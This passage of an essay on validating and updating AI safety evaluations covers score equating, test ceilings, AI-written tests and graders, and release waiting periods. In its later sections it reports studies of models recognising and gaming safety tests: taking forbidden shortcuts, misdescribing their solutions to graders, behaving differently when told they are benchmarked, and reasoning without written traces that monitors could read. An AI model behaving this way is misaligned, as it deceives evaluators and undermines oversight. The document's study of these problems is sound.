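If the questions change, evaluators need a way to compare new scores with old ones. Examiners usually do this by equating, which adjusts scores for differences in difficulty between versions of a test. The makers of the SAT, an American college admission test, have used it since 1941. To measure the differences, examiners typically either repeat some questions in both versions or give the versions to similar groups of students. This is easier for AI evaluators, who can give both versions in full to the same panel of frozen models, which don't get tired or remember the first version.

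Take a constructed example. A regulator has approved a chemistry test on which a model passes, meaning that it counts as low risk, if it scores below 40 percent. The keeper draws a new version from a secret bank of questions and runs both versions on a panel of frozen models. They average 60 percent on the old version, with a standard deviation of 12 points, and 52 percent on the new one, with a standard deviation of 10. The simplest form of equating treats two scores as equivalent if they are the same number of standard deviations from their averages:

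old score = 60 + (12/10) × (new score − 52)

A model that scores 47 percent on the new version would have scored about 60 + 1.2 × (−5), or 54 percent, on the old one. By the same equation, the old limit of 40 percent becomes 35.3 percent on the new version. If the regulator had left the limit at 40, models that would have scored up to 45.6 percent on the old version would have passed, only because the new questions were harder.

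The equation fails for models much stronger than those in the panel. A score of 90 percent on the new version converts to an impossible 105.6 percent on the old one. A curve that levels off near 100 percent would avoid this, but evaluators would still have no data on models that strong.

Leaked questions can also distort the conversion. If the old questions had got into the panel's training data and raised its average on the old version from 60 to 66, every converted score would be 6 points too high. The keeper should therefore run the panel before the old questions leak, and save the results.

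A question bank can also run out. Suppose it holds 5,000 questions and each version of the test uses 500 new ones, which is enough for ten versions. Six developers that each released a model every two months would need 36 versions a year, so the bank would last a little over three months. The keeper could safely reuse questions only if developers never saw them, as in NIST's AI Technology Evaluation programme.

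### Expiry dates and ceilings

A regulator can also limit how long an approval lasts. A fixed expiry date is easy to administer but can be badly wrong. If a regulator had approved The Last Ones for 12 months at the start of April 2026, the approval would still have been valid in December, after models had beaten a much harder network. An approval set to end once any model succeeded in more than half its attempts would have lapsed in May.

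Evaluators should also state a ceiling, above which the test can't show how capable a model is. When a blood sample has more of a substance than the analyser can measure, clinical laboratories routinely report the result as "greater than" the upper limit, or dilute the sample and measure it again. The equivalent report for GPT-6.2 Astra would be a success rate of at least 78 percent on Zero Energy under the stated conditions.

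Evaluators can do something like dilution by giving a model less time or fewer tokens until it starts to fail. A chemist who dilutes a sample tenfold can multiply the reading by ten, but nobody has a comparable rule for how much ability a model loses when given a tenth of the tokens. The institute found that Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, so the token limit affects measured performance.

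A test that has reached its ceiling for the best models may still be useful for weaker ones. The institute could keep using The Last Ones to find out when an open-weight model reaches the level that Mythos Preview reached in April. When a test's approval expires for the newest models, there is a gap until a replacement is ready, and Zero Energy took five months. The regulator would have to decide beforehand what rule applies during the gap. It could, for instance, require developers to treat an untested model as capable of the attack.

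### Using AI to write and check tests

AI can make tests faster to build. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Perez and colleagues used language models to write 154 sets of questions about models' behaviour. People who checked the questions agreed with 90 to 100 percent of the labels. But most of the questions were short and easy to check, so this is weak evidence about whether AI could build a reliable chemistry test or a secure network.

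Grading depends even more on the task. In the institutes' joint tests, automated judges disagreed with people much more often about whether an agent had behaved acceptably than about narrow factual criteria. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* adds that a test takes on the biases and faults of the model that grades it. Two judges from the same model family may share a fault, so their agreement is only weak evidence that a grade is right.

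Human reviewers can also misjudge a model's behavior. A researcher who writes as peralice ran Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on tasks that tempt a model to cheat, then read some of the runs that an automated grader had marked as cheating (peralice, 2026, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*). The model's explanations seemed so honest that peralice first suspected false alarms. A closer look showed that the grader was right, because the model had described its solution as using slightly different numbers from the ones in its code.

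AI is probably most useful for building tests in which software can check the result. For example, an evaluator could have a model generate many small computer networks, each with a hidden code that only a successful attacker could read. Experts would still need to check a sample for unintended shortcuts. Reviewing 400 tasks at ten minutes each would take about 67 hours, or less than a week for two people. It would be much harder to use AI to speed up studies of whether a good score on those networks predicts real attacks.

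### Problems that faster work does not remove

Writing new questions, however quickly, doesn't stop models from recognising a test, and more models are gaining this ability. In June, Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to nearly the level of American ones within a few months.

Hsu and Arnesen, two researchers at OpenAI, compared how six models behave in tests and in comparable real use (*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, 2026). They used long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide what to do. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for changed its behaviour substantially, in opposite directions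 depending on whether the stated purpose was right or wrong.

In peralice's experiment, Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34 percent of runs in one environment, but in only 7 percent after peralice added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, barely changed, falling from 57 to 53 percent. Peralice spent a couple of days on the experiment, tested only this environment, and calls the result very tentative. Still, the OpenAI models looked worse in tests than in use, while Fable 5.2 looked better when told it was in a benchmark. Evaluators therefore can't apply one standard correction, and a correction based on Fable 5.1 would have been wrong for Fable 5.2.

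It is also getting harder for evaluators to see how models reach their answers. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and evaluators read it to find out whether a model lacked an ability, misunderstood the task or suspected it was being tested. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than the UK institute had expected.

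One reason is that models can solve harder problems without writing anything down. The institute found that GPT-6 Astra could do this with mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*.

The two problems make each other worse. Evaluators often count how many times a model writes that it may be in a test. If that count falls, the transcripts alone can't show whether the model has become less suspicious or has stopped writing its suspicions down.

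### Slowing the releases

The alternative to faster testing is slower development. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies should slow their progress so that risk prevention "has time to keep up". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, outlines legislation that would include mandatory testing and a speed limit. The speed limit would be a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a developer could use a model with significantly greater capabilities to improve future models. A government agency could lengthen the wait.

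Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment and may extend it (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026). It has also delayed its next model by six weeks, to January, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026).

The proposed waiting period would by itself delay only the next model, since the developer could sell the current one from the first day. In 90 days, evaluators could run existing automated tests, have a second laboratory repeat them and check the grading. They could also complete a human uplift study with two weeks of work by novices, if the volunteers and the laboratory were ready at the start. Anthropic's 14 days would cover only the novices' two weeks, with no time to recruit them or analyse the results.

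Ninety days is not enough to build another Zero Energy, let alone to validate a test against real harm. If the wait added its full length to the two months between OpenAI's models, the interval would grow to four or five months, and a 52-month validation process would span 10 to 13 new models instead of 26. The real effect would probably be smaller, because developers could do other work while they waited.

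Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. These are medians with very wide uncertainty, but they suggest that the whole policy would gain evaluators about as much time as the UK institute needed to build one network.

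Lifland supports the waiting period but thinks safety requires many years of slowdown, and therefore an agreement with China. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. Amodei rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, because he thinks authoritarian countries must not build the technology first and because a pause would delay its benefits.

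The extra time would help only if someone used it for measurement. In June the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviewed a proposal for regulation from OpenAI and found that the measurement methods, thresholds and assessor institutions the plan depended on mostly did not yet exist.

### Whether validation will always come too late

Even waiting several years might not solve the problem. Researchers can relate scores to harm only for models whose effects they already know, so every model in a validation study is older than the one the regulator has to judge, and usually weaker. More money and faster software would shorten the delay, but the data still wouldn't include the newest model. If that model also shows a new kind of ability, as the Astra models did on Zero Energy, the old relation between score and harm may no longer hold.

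Drug regulators also have to evaluate products they have never seen, but their problem is milder. A new drug acts on the same human kidney as earlier drugs, so what regulators learned from those drugs about signs of kidney damage usually still applies. AI evaluators have nothing equally stable to rely on when they interpret a score.

Other parts of AI evaluation are stable. The metrologists' Guide on uncertainty dates from 1993 and ISO's standard for comparing laboratories from 1994, and both apply to a model released last week. The calculation behind the 78 percent figure for GPT-6.2 Astra uses only the number of runs and successes. A protocol that specifies how to count unfinished runs will still be useful when every current model is obsolete. A laboratory's skill in finding faults in its own software will also remain useful, as American clinical laboratories have shown through 80 years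 of new instruments and tests.

This is a good reason to pay for those parts first. But it only partly answers the objection, because a competent laboratory with a correct error estimate can still measure something that no longer predicts harm.

The objection also applies much more strongly to reassuring results than to alarming ones. When GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy, it showed directly that it could attack that kind of network, so the result didn't need years of validation. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure is much harder to interpret. To treat it as evidence of safety, a regulator would need to know how often models that fail on Zero Energy succeed against real companies, and by the time researchers had worked that out, few people might still be using GPT-5.6 Sol. A regulator can therefore act on a successful attack at once, but should be slow to treat a failed one as grounds for lifting a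 safeguard.
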